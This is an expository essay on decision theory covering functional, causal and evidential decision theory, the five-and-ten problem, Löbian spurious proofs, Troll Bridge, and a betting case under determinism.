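FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It intervenes on the output of the decision procedure instead of the physical act. It also doesn't condition on x, but uses x only to identify the output in question, which is the one the procedure gives when it receives x. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that intervenes on a whole policy, as Dai's revised theory does, but they think the difference between the versions matters only when several agents are involved.

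In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the procedure's output is at the top. One arrow runs from it to the act, and another runs to the prediction and from there to the contents of the box. The act and the contents determine the payout. CDT intervenes on the act, which leaves the prediction unchanged. FDT sets the procedure's output, so both the act and the prediction change. The expected values are then the same as under EDT, and FDT recommends taking one box.

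In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twin's act takes the place of the prediction. If the top node is set to "cooperate", both twins cooperate and you get $1,000,000. If it is set to "defect", both defect and you get $1,000. No setting makes one twin cooperate and the other defect, so the calculation leaves out the extra $1,000 that favors defecting under CDT.

Suppose the twin runs your procedure only with probability c, and otherwise makes a choice unconnected with yours. Cooperating then gains an expected $1,000,000c through the twin and gives up $1,000, so FDT recommends it whenever c is above one in a thousand. Lewis's version of CDT had the same threshold for taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In these cases, FDT gives the advice Lewis's formula would give someone who thought that copies and predictions depend on her choice.

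FDT also differs from EDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with a case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. You may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether you do, and demands $1,000 by letter. It sends the letter only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will refuse. Once the letter arrives, paying proves that you have no termites, so EDT recommends paying. Even perfect self-knowledge would not change this recommendation, so the tickle defence cannot help. Under FDT, your output affects whether you receive a letter, but not whether you have termites. If you have termites with probability p, being a payer costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − p) on average and prevents nothing, so FDT recommends refusing, as does CDT. An EDT agent that chose its policy before any letter arrived would also refuse, so EDT goes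 wrong here because it updates on the letter.

### Supposing the impossible

A deterministic procedure gives only one output for a given input, so an FDT agent that considers other outputs is supposing something as impossible as a different answer to 123 × 456. These suppositions are called logical counterfactuals. Schwarz had refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) he complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to calculate probabilities under these suppositions.

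He sees several obstacles. Mathematicians suppose impossible things in order to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. On that model, if FDT in fact recommends one box, "if it recommended two, the box would be full" is as true as "if it recommended two, the box would be empty". The agent's probabilities may also become incoherent, because it has to remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that basic arithmetic rules out. It is also unclear how much else should change when you suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, and whether you should hold its answers to all other problems fixed.

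Yudkowsky and Soares had conceded much of this in advance. They call the lack of a method for discovering these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and their formula takes the graph as given. They consider the difficulty technical, since people reason comfortably about what would follow from an unproved conjecture even though it may turn out to be impossible. The comparison holds only while the reasoner doesn't know the answer. If an agent can prove what it will do, some of its proofs about the alternatives can be seriously misleading. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein tried to formalize such reasoning using causal graphs and searches for proofs.

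They also argue that CDT has the same problem, because a deterministic agent can perform only one act. Schwarz disagrees. When he imagines you taking one box, he also imagines your decision procedure recommending it. Someone could have such a procedure, so he is not supposing anything impossible.

This leads Schwarz to suggest that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Yudkowsky and Soares had considered something similar, in which the agent imagines running a different procedure. They objected that the predictor has modelled the agent's actual procedure, so the agent must still imagine that procedure giving a different output. But this follows only if we hold fixed whom the predictor examined. If the agent had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have examined that agent and made a different prediction. Schwarz's supposition therefore gives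 FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem without requiring the agent to imagine anything impossible.

Schwarz's proposal does not obviously give FDT's answer for twins, which is to cooperate. If you had been a different kind of person, a twin who grew up on the other side of the world would not have changed, and you would do better by defecting. To make the twin change too, you have to suppose a change in the procedure you share, which is the supposition Schwarz wanted to avoid.

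Schwarz thinks functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong to count so much as part of an agent's choice. He imagines a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, the man might never have been born, so FDT recommends having children. Followers of FDT in this position lead worse lives than followers of causal decision theory. A reader replied that the story is impossible if the father's choice is certain to match the son's, since every earlier generation would have needed the same reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only a strong probability, which is enough for the son's calculation to work.

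### The bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a more drastic case. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see that it holds a bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. A predictor, long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb there only if the simulation took the right-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, and it left a note saying it expected you to take the right-hand box. No one else is left in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

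MacAskill reports that FDT recommends the left-hand box, because if your procedure's output were "left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen left too, and there would be no bomb. He thinks this recommendation breaks a principle that any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, you should choose the act with the best outcome if you know for certain what each act will bring.

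Demski replied beneath the essay that a UDT agent tries to maximize expected utility according to its prior, the probabilities it had before any observations. By that standard, a policy of going left leads to death once in 10²⁴ cases and costs nothing in the rest, while going right almost always costs $100. Going left is better unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. Demski adds that a well-posed problem must specify how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge them on all the situations this process produces.

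MacAskill finds the standard unconvincing. If you used to prefer avocado sandwiches but now find you prefer hummus, you should order hummus, whatever your prior was. Demski agrees, but points out that you would also order hummus under UDT, because the best policy by the old probabilities is to order whichever you turn out to like. Another reader notes that the bomb case is ambiguous. If the simulation saw an empty left-hand box, you can follow the policy "go left if the box is empty and right if it holds a bomb", and under UDT you then pay the $100. The alarming recommendation arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

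Even in that version, the bomb raises the same issue as Alice's low card. She knows that showing the card will cost her nothing and hiding it will cost her 25 cents, so she violates Guaranteed Payoffs by hiding it. Anyone who approves of her hiding it must allow an exception to the principle, and needs a reason not to allow another for the bomb. CDT and EDT both recommend the right-hand box, so this objection is to the refusal to update and leaves open whether you choose for your copies.

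### When two things run the same algorithm

MacAskill's other main objection concerns the copies. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever the ordinary one shows a minus. The two machines compute different things if the foreign sign means "negative", but run the same algorithm in different notation if it means "positive". MacAskill believes that no further fact settles which description is right. Whether a predictor has run your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, would then depend on how someone interprets the predictor's symbols.

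The objection is weaker for exact copies than for predictors built differently from the people they predict. Any reading of the symbols that fits one of two physically identical machines also fits the other, so they run the same algorithm as long as you read both the same way. MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs a great many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match your decision procedure, FDT might require you to imagine the economy changing along with your choice.

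Many predictors do not run anyone's algorithm. MacAskill imagines one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and cancer, and recommends taking both boxes. The examiners Neal describes, who rely on statistical patterns, could be predictors of this kind. Demski suggested that FDT's defenders might accept the result. MacAskill thinks this would make FDT much less appealing, because people who favour taking one box do not usually care how the predictor makes its prediction.

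He also imagines turning a lesion into a predictor by tiny steps. At some point, FDT must switch from two boxes to one, and he finds it implausible that such a small physical change could matter so much. But any theory that compares expected values switches when one overtakes another, so a sudden switch alone is not a fault. With the usual prizes, FDT would switch when the probability that the prediction depends on your procedure passed one in a thousand. The difficulty is saying what that probability should be for a crude model of you. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that your control over a model should fall off sharply as it becomes less like you, and ask how this would work.

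### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results. They believe that FDT agents do at least as well as their rivals in every "fair" problem, one where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. In one example, a blackmailer threatens to publish a secret that would cost you $1,000,000 unless you pay $1,000, but she targets only people she expects to pay. Someone known to refuse loses less on average than someone known to pay, as long as the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one in a thousand refusers. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even after you have received the threat.

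Schwarz replies that once you are being blackmailed, avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He grants that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. He also rejects the fairness test, because a two-boxer will say that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends partly on what is already in the box. He would compare how agents fare in the same situation, however they came to be in it, and by that measure selfish CDT agents usually do better. To build an agent that resists blackmail, you could give a CDT agent enough pride to make paying unattractive.

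MacAskill thinks that CDT and EDT assess acts, while the argument from results assesses procedures or kinds of people. A causal theorist can assess both, and may conclude that defecting is the right act even though a cooperative person is the right kind of person to be. Later critics go further and deny that FDT can be compared with CDT or EDT at all. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) keeps the recommendations but explains them as cooperation with your past self instead of as a theory of rational choice.

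This would explain Alice's secrecy and paying in counterfactual mugging, where an earlier self would have wanted to commit. It explains cooperating with a distant twin less well, since a causal theorist's earlier self would have had no reason to commit to cooperating.

### Where the boundary goes

An older version of LessWrong's UDT page, *Updateless decision theory*, presents the theory as a way to treat the agent as part of its world. It shares Topper's objection that CDT treats the decision as uncaused, or "magic". But FDT also sets a node by hand and ignores whatever leads into it. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky writes that CDT cuts the act off from the agent's source code, whereas TDT cuts the decision formula's output off from the formula's initial conditions. The agent's body and all its copies are now inside the world, but the procedure's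 output is still outside it for the purpose of comparing options.

FDT therefore completely drops the part of the separation assumption that rules out models of the agent in the world. It can also treat a copy of the agent differently from an equally accurate questionnaire, which neither EDT nor CDT could do. It works in many cases where the agent predicts its own choice. An FDT agent can be almost sure that it will take one box and that the box is full, and still leave the other box behind, because it imagines the full box's contents changing with its output. But the agent still chooses from a fixed list of options, all but one of which are now logically impossible.

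Treating the agent as an algorithm leads to an awkward position on logical omniscience. The agent must be uncertain of its own output, yet it needs a graph of everything in the world that depends on that output. Updatelessness requires even more knowledge. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an earlier self can choose the best policy only if it can foresee every situation that might arise, but an agent smaller than its world will keep thinking of possibilities it had not considered.

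The dispute between causal and evidential decision theory can also arise over an algorithm's output. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT that conditions on the procedure's output instead of intervening on it, though nobody has yet defined the probabilities it would need. Suppose your procedure is more likely to return "cooperate" if a certain huge number is prime, and a stranger will pay you $1,000,000 if it is prime. Neither of you has checked. Cooperating would then be evidence that the number is prime, just as abstaining from smoking is evidence that you don't have the lesion. The evidential version treats this as a reason to cooperate, while FDT does not, because whether the number is prime does not depend on what you decide.

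## The five-and-ten problem and the argument of Embedded Agency, from 2013

An agent that follows FDT must suppose that its procedure gives an output it does not give, and nobody has worked out how to do this. In Newcomb's problem it is hard to tell whether a proposed method works, because people disagree about the right answer. The five-and-ten problem, which Benja Fallenstein described in 2013, raises the same difficulty without a predictor or a twin, and people agree about its right answer.

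A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table. You may take one, and you care only about the money. Everyone agrees that you should take the $10. The hard part is writing a general procedure that reliably takes it, even when the procedure can reason about its own code.

An EDT agent that has studied its code and is certain that it will take the $10 assigns probability zero to taking the $5, so the probabilities it needs conditional on that act are again zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out that dropping logical omniscience does not solve this problem, because an agent with limited reasoning power may still work out what it will do.

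An undefined value is an obvious fault, but an agent that relies on proofs instead of probabilities can get a definite answer that leads it to take the $5.

### How a program proves its way to $5

Demski and Garrabrant describe two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code.

- The agent, A, spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.
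- The universe, U, returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5.

A always takes the $5 if its search for a proof is long enough, even though its default is the $10 and it switches only if it can prove that the $5 is better.

In ordinary formal logic, "if X then Y" is a material conditional, which is false only when X is true and Y is false. It is therefore true whenever X is false, so "if Paris is in Spain, then snow is green" is true.

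The other fact is Löb's theorem, from 1955. With □P for "P is provable", it reads:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that statement only for sentences it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because you might expect a reliable system to be able to prove it for every sentence.

Now let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

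1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. A's search will find the proof. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so A returns 5.
3. U then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
4. A does not return 10, so the second half of P is true too, simply because its "if" clause is false.
5. Both halves are true. So if P has a proof, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only logic and the code of the two programs, so A's own proof system can reproduce them. It can therefore prove □P → P.
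7. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
8. A finds the proof and returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. A has made no logical error, and P is true. But "if A returns 10 then U returns 0" is true only because A does not return 10, and "if A returns 10 then U returns 10" is also true. The mistake is in A's design, which uses a material conditional to represent what would happen. A longer search would not correct it, because it would only make A more likely to find the spurious proof.

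"Embedded Agency" admits that its example cheats slightly by having A return 5 when it finds a proof and 10 by default. A fairer agent would search from the shortest proofs upward, accept the first one that gave a payoff for each act, and take the act with the higher payoff. This agent takes the $10 here, because it can quickly read the payoffs off U's code. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If U computed the same payoffs in a sufficiently complicated way, the shortest proof would bypass the complications and be spurious.

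People do not seem to get stuck in this way. Demski discusses why in the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier version of the same material. If you are certain that you will take the $10, you may believe something absurd about the alternative, such as that you would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief does no harm, since you take the $10 anyway. But a program could be equally certain that it will take the $5 and believe something equally absurd about the $10, and it would then have no way to discover its mistake.

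### Attempted repairs

Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons to doubt that a little uncertainty about its own act would solve the agent's problem. People often suggest this solution because no machine can be certain that its hardware works. First, an agent that is only 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the spurious proof for that 95%. Second, giving an act a small probability makes its value well defined but doesn't ensure that the value is sensible.

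Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and the damage subtracts 100. Given that the agent goes right, its circuits are damaged, so under EDT going right is worth 10 − 100 = −90. The agent therefore goes left. Because it always does so, the probabilities in this calculation are accurate, and nothing will prompt the agent to revise them. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that if the agent always goes left because of this reasoning, it has gone wrong.

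This has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, since going right is a symptom of the damage and does not cause it. A CDT agent considers damage equally unlikely on both paths, and goes right. Under the tickle defence, the EDT agent would check its circuits before choosing. But if it found them sound, it would become certain that it was about to go left, and the value of going right would again be zero divided by zero.

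A reader called Gurkenglas proposed a subtler version, in which the agent gives every act at least an infinitesimal probability, which avoids dividing by zero without affecting the result. Garrabrant replied that this in effect gives the agent a private random signal that is guaranteed to change nothing else in the world. He thinks an agent with such a signal can calculate what each act would cause, so the repair amounts to building in CDT.

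He also thought the proposal had "snuck in" a separation between agent and environment, which a designer could get wrong. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the $10. If the agent reasons that the twins always match, its expected payout is 5 + 5p, which favours the $10. If it has a Löbian proof that its twin takes the $5, its expected payout is 5 − 5p, which favours the $5. An agent that falls back on the $5 when its proofs conflict will take the $5, and so will its twin, which completes the proof. Gurkenglas answered that the twin would have the same infinitesimal chance of doing otherwise, so nobody could prove what it would do. This answer works, but only if the agent's model includes the random signal in every copy of the agent.

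Another repair, the chicken rule, makes an agent do the opposite of whatever it proves about its own action. If it proves that it will not take the $10, it takes the $10. As long as its logic is consistent, it can therefore never prove what it will do. According to Garrabrant, such an agent will eventually prove that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10. The rule restores the part of the separation assumption called no self-prediction, by making false anything the agent proves about its own action. It works only if the agent draws every consequence of what it has proved. An agent with a haphazard search might fail to prove "I take $5" but prove "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and so complete the spurious proof without triggering the rule.

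An agent might instead learn from experience, but it never sees the results of acts it does not take. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. An agent that uses one to choose between 5 and 10 is not guaranteed to end up taking 10.

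The usual remedy is for the agent to explore by taking a random action with some small probability. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an exploring agent can learn realistic values if it plays enough similar games. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about the rest. Garrabrant adds that some experiments are irreversible, such as an agent switching itself off.

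Even a well-designed agent that learns by exploring can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is a superb judge of character or can read its source code. She may be unable to foresee a random theft, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing, so the agent's experimental thefts turn out well. If it stole as a matter of course, she would see that it was untrustworthy. Exploration reveals only the results of stealing unpredictably, so the agent doesn't learn the results of being someone who steals, which it needs to know.

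A random choice cuts the act off from its usual causes, as an intervention does, so an exploring agent tends to learn the values that CDT uses. For the same reason, agents with private coins learn to defect against their twins. An agent can therefore learn to take the $10 by exploring, but if the predictor cannot foresee the random choices, the agent will also learn to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

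### Posing a problem from outside

We can easily write down what the agent should have concluded, which is that it would get $10 by taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that this is easy only because we are outside the problem. We describe the situation first and then supply an agent, and if that agent does badly, we try another. But to swap agents, we must already have divided the world into an agent and everything else, "with a hole for the agent". They consider making this division most of the work. The agent cannot make it in the same way, because it will only ever see one act and one result, and so cannot observe how the outcome depends on its act.

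This supports the charge that both EDT and CDT take the options as given. Newcomb's problem comes with a table with a row for each act, and neither theory explains how a chooser who is part of the world could construct it. But the argument does not show that the dispute depends on this shared premise. Once someone has separated the agent from its environment, both theories recommend the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, but they still disagree in Newcomb's problem.

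Demski and Garrabrant compare setting up a decision to cutting a piece with your outline out of the world. In the five-and-ten problem, the difficulty is how to make the cut at all. In Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, it is that several parts of the world have roughly the same outline as you. In these terms, a causal theorist cuts out one piece, and a defender of FDT cuts out every piece that runs the same procedure. Both have to cut something out, so the need to do so does not favour either of them.

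Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no correct counterfactuals, and that the way we set up decision problems may be fooling us. But even if counterfactuals are subjective and each agent invents its own, they think there is still something to explain, because intelligent agents do *something* in the real world when they make decisions. People take the $10 without difficulty, whereas the formal reasoners that researchers write down keep running into trouble. If counterfactuals are inventions, some lead to the $10 and others to the $5, and a theory of choice should be able to tell them apart. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because the confusion arises even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum, not because they worry that future machines will fail at such choices.

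### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) presents a result by Sam Eisenstat that is a problem for agents that follow the chicken rule. The agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it, which is worth −10. Demski gives several versions, each defining "dumb" for a different kind of agent.

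In the EDT version, the agent assigns probability zero to anything it can disprove. If it assigns probability zero to crossing, the chicken rule requires it to cross. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher conditional expected value, and does not cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

You would expect the agent to weigh the risk. If it thought there was a 1% chance that it would be crossing for the dumb reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", and consider this argument:

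1. Suppose that Q has a proof and that the agent crosses.
2. An agent that respects proofs values crossing at −10 and the stream at 0. So it did not cross because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if Q has a proof, Q is true. The agent can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem Q has a proof.

The agent is now certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it wades through the stream. It would do the same if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit. The argument does not depend on logical omniscience, since the agent only has to find this one proof. Demski reports that an agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find the proof and never cross again. Random exploration does not help if the troll also punishes random crossings,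 because a similar proof then applies.

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The agent refuses to cross because it treats crossing as a symptom of a fault in its own reasoning. It reaches this view by adding the act to what it knows and seeing what follows, which is the basic idea of EDT. Demski has often defended EDT in similar cases, but he says those defences fail here.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he explains why rival theories can pass the test. If an agent's beliefs about what *would* happen are separate from its conditional probabilities, it could have proved Q and still believe that the bridge would stand if it crossed, so step 2 fails. This is true of any theory with its own notion of counterfactuals, whether they concern physical causes, as in CDT, or logical ones, as in FDT. Troll Bridge was originally presented as an argument for such theories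 by Eisenstat, who thought of counterfactual beliefs as subjective, like probabilities, and bound by only a few rules of coherence. One rule is that what you believe would happen if you did something must match what happens when you do it.

Some readers doubted that the agent makes a mistake. One restated the reasoning of a purely proof-based agent facing a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent reasons that if it crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and so proved that its logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the agent concludes that it had better not cross.

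Demski answered with a chess analogy. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she does not make the move. In the later discussion, he conceded that this reasoning can be sensible if she has an independent reason to doubt her play, but said it is crazy if the move looks dumb only because she expects to play badly after making it.

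The objection has some force for the proof-based agent, which cannot prove that its logic is consistent and will not act without a proof. Demski thinks the verdict on that agent depends on whether it is unreasonable for an agent to treat its act as controlling whether arithmetic is consistent. The EDT agent has less excuse, because it can take risks and had no reason to think crossing was dumb until it followed an argument that relied on its own refusal.

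Troll Bridge did not persuade Demski to adopt causal decision theory. He also argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Eisenstat came to accept this argument. Demski therefore wants the two kinds of expectation to agree in real situations, but without the agent calculating one from the other. At the bridge, both expectations for crossing would be 10. If Q had a proof, the conditional expectation would fall to −10 but the counterfactual one could stay at 10, so the agent might cross for a good reason. The argument for Q therefore fails, and the conditional expectation stays at 10. In 2021 Demski had not yet constructed a theory with this property.

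Löb's theorem is also a problem when an agent asks whether it will keep its own properties over time. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe it as a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their acts meet some criterion. They sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility instead, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

### Supposing that you had different code

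Jessica Taylor wants to avoid logical counterfactuals. In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), she imagines a robot that learns its source code is A, thinks it can do either X or Y, and does X. Later it simulates A and finds that A returns X. To keep believing that it could have done Y, it has to imagine A returning Y, which is impossible. Taylor thinks there can be no good account of such worlds, because reasoning about them must eventually lead to a contradiction.

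One response is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened, a view she calls counterfactual nonrealism. The robot doesn't know yet what it will do, so it compares conditionals such as "if I do X, then Q". Once it has acted and knows its code, every conditional about the other act is true just because its "if" part is false, like "if Paris is in Spain, then snow is green". Spurious proofs remain a danger. It is also hard for one agent to judge another's choice, since the two may know different things and so accept different conditionals.

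In 2020 Taylor preferred a view she called policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had done Y, its code would have been a different program, B, and it would have seen B when it inspected its code. Its programmers would also have written B, so supposing Y means supposing a different past, but it involves no contradiction. Schwarz's suggestion that you suppose yourself to be a different kind of agent works in much the same way. Taylor argues that spurious proofs do no harm on this view. The agent may prove that code A takes the $5, but if it took the $10 its code would not be A, so the proof doesn't show what would happen if it took the $10.

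Demski objected that a world in which you have different code may differ in other ways too. Suppose an agent has played many rounds in which going left always paid 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a version of itself that goes right despite this experience. Such versions might exist mostly in worlds where going right usually pays 100, in which case the agent would go right. Taylor replied that the logical counterfactual is even stranger, since it requires a program that always picks the best act to pick a worse one.

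Taylor also compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion, and expected her view to have much in common with EDT, because both treat the kind of agent you are as a consequence of your policy. Causal theorists will object to this for the same reason that they choose to smoke in the lesion case. Her proposal removes the contradiction but does not settle this part of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

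Taylor later decided that policy-dependent source code works less well than she had thought, partly because it needs a collection of deterministic worlds instead of one. She moved back towards nonrealism after modelling the five-and-ten problem in linear logic, in which using a premise consumes it. With one dollar, you can derive a candy bar or a gumball, but not both. Similarly, the premise "I am at the start" can lead to "I have $5" or to "I have $10". While planning, the agent can construct either derivation, but the logic doesn't let a fact about what happens if it takes the $5 hold alongside a fact about what happens if it takes the $10.

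In Taylor's model, the agent may conclude that its program returns "ten" once it has taken the $10, but it may not use this connection between its code and its act beforehand. Taylor notes that the model would not work for a program that had to answer within a fixed number of steps, because the agent could run the program and learn its act in advance. So her model keeps both options open by ruling out self-prediction, although the five-and-ten problem was meant to show how an agent could choose without that restriction.

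### Explaining counterfactuals by counterfactuals

Chris Leong, who also writes on LessWrong, argues that we can understand counterfactuals only by using them. He rejects Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as our own, and concludes that counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. To justify one way of constructing them, you would ask how well it would serve you if you adopted it, in the various circumstances you might face. Both the adoption and the circumstances are counterfactual, so the justification is circular. Leong accepts this because he thinks we would otherwise reach a point where we can give no justification at all.

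He offered a $1,000 prize for the best essay on the idea. The winner, a contributor called tailcalled, argues in *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* that people made up counterfactuals but not causality. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and real causes determine how each fares, so the best agents from such a process will use causal reasoning. This may explain why people reason causally, but it does not show that they should do so in problems unlike those that shaped them.

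Leong's *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* applies his view to an argument by Stephen Casper, who thinks decision theory is about which source code you should be running. Casper imagines someone outside the universe who uses CDT to choose the code for an agent inside it, and concludes that this designer would choose FDT. The argument seems to defeat itself, because if CDT is mistaken, we have no reason to trust its recommendation. Leong replies that we have to start reasoning from somewhere, but may give up our starting point as we adjust our principles and judgements to fit one another.

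Casper's designer stands outside the world and compares the agents he could put into it, which is the position Demski and Garrabrant describe. A causal theorist can accept Casper's result and still recommend taking both boxes, because the designer chooses before the prediction and the agent chooses after it.

### Whether the question is sharper than Newcomb's

The five-and-ten problem has an advantage over Newcomb's problem because everyone agrees on the answer. You can write down a procedure, prove what it does, and reject it if it takes the $5. Researchers have ruled out some plausible designs this way, so the question of how an agent can evaluate acts it will not perform is more precise than the older question of how many boxes to take. But the test does not settle that older question, because both causal and evidential procedures can pass. An agent with a ready-made causal graph takes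 the $10, and so does an EDT agent with a suitable chicken rule.

One might hope that an agent that learned to evaluate its acts would also learn which counterfactuals are right in Newcomb's problem. Demski considers an agent that plays many rounds against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one. Let p be the agent's probability, before it acts, that it will take one box. It considers two hypotheses about what each act would bring:

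| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: the contents are already fixed | 10p | 1 + 10p |
| Logical: the contents match the act | 10 | 1 |

If the agent is sure what it will do, both hypotheses make the same prediction about that act and differ only about the other one. For example, if it is sure it will take both boxes, p is 0 and both hypotheses predict $1.

Suppose the agent is unsure, with p at 0.5, and takes one box. The physical hypothesis predicted $5, the logical hypothesis predicted $10, and the agent gets $10. This result does not favor the logical hypothesis, because the agent now knows that it took one box, so p rises to 1 and the physical hypothesis also gives $10 for that act. The physical hypothesis now gives $11 for taking both boxes, and no experience can show that this is wrong, because the agent did not take both.

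Demski regards this as a failure to learn, and suggests testing the hypotheses with bets that are refunded if the agent does not perform the act in question. The logical hypothesis would then win money in the uncertain rounds and lose nothing on acts that never happened. But the fair price of a refundable bet is ordinarily a conditional probability, which is what EDT uses. A causal theorist who thinks conditional probabilities are the wrong guide to action has no reason to use such bets to judge what would have happened.

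## Choosers governed by the laws of nature, from 2014

Programs that reason about their own code have trouble supposing that they act differently, and philosophers reached a similar problem from physics, without computers or predictors. Suppose the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the full state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes its state at every other time. Then the laws and the state of the world ten million years ago already fix whether you will raise your hand a minute from now. Raising it gives you evidence about that past or those laws, although you cannot cause either to be different.

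CDT tells you to vary your act while holding fixed everything you cannot affect. Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, points out that nobody can do this in a deterministic world. The past and the laws are beyond your control, but together they entail what you will do. If you suppose that you do something else, at least one of them has to change.

### A bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into a betting problem, which he published in 2014 and had already set out in a draft, *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010). Suzie must either raise or lower her hand. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers it. Her payoffs are:

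| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism but believes she is free to raise or lower her hand. She knows that if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P is false and she loses $1. EDT therefore recommends lowering it.

Under CDT, the probability p that P is true must be the same in both rows, because her act cannot affect what happened in 10 million BC. Raising is worth 10p − (1 − p), or 11p − 1. Lowering is worth p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. Raising is worth $9 more whatever p is, so CDT recommends a bet that Suzie is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win. Making up her mind does not change the recommendation, because once she is sure that she will raise her hand, she expects to lose $1 but thinks she would have lost $10 by lowering it.

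That $10 loss comes from a world that Suzie is certain is not the real one. In Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the nearest world in which she acts differently has the same past as ours until just before the act. Then a small miracle, such as one extra neuron firing, breaks our laws and moves her hand. The $10 prize for raising also requires a miracle. Ahmed concludes that by raising her hand, Suzie in effect bets $1 at ten to one that something is about to break a law of nature, though she is certain that nothing will.

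The case has the structure of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where raising the hand corresponds to taking both boxes. Ahmed thinks it is more damaging to CDT for two reasons. First, many thoughtful people would take both boxes even from a perfect predictor, but everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and pubs, preferred to lower the hand. The causal theorists among them insisted that CDT did not really recommend raising it. Second, he says that many sensible people believe in determinism, whereas only an eccentric believes in perfect predictors.

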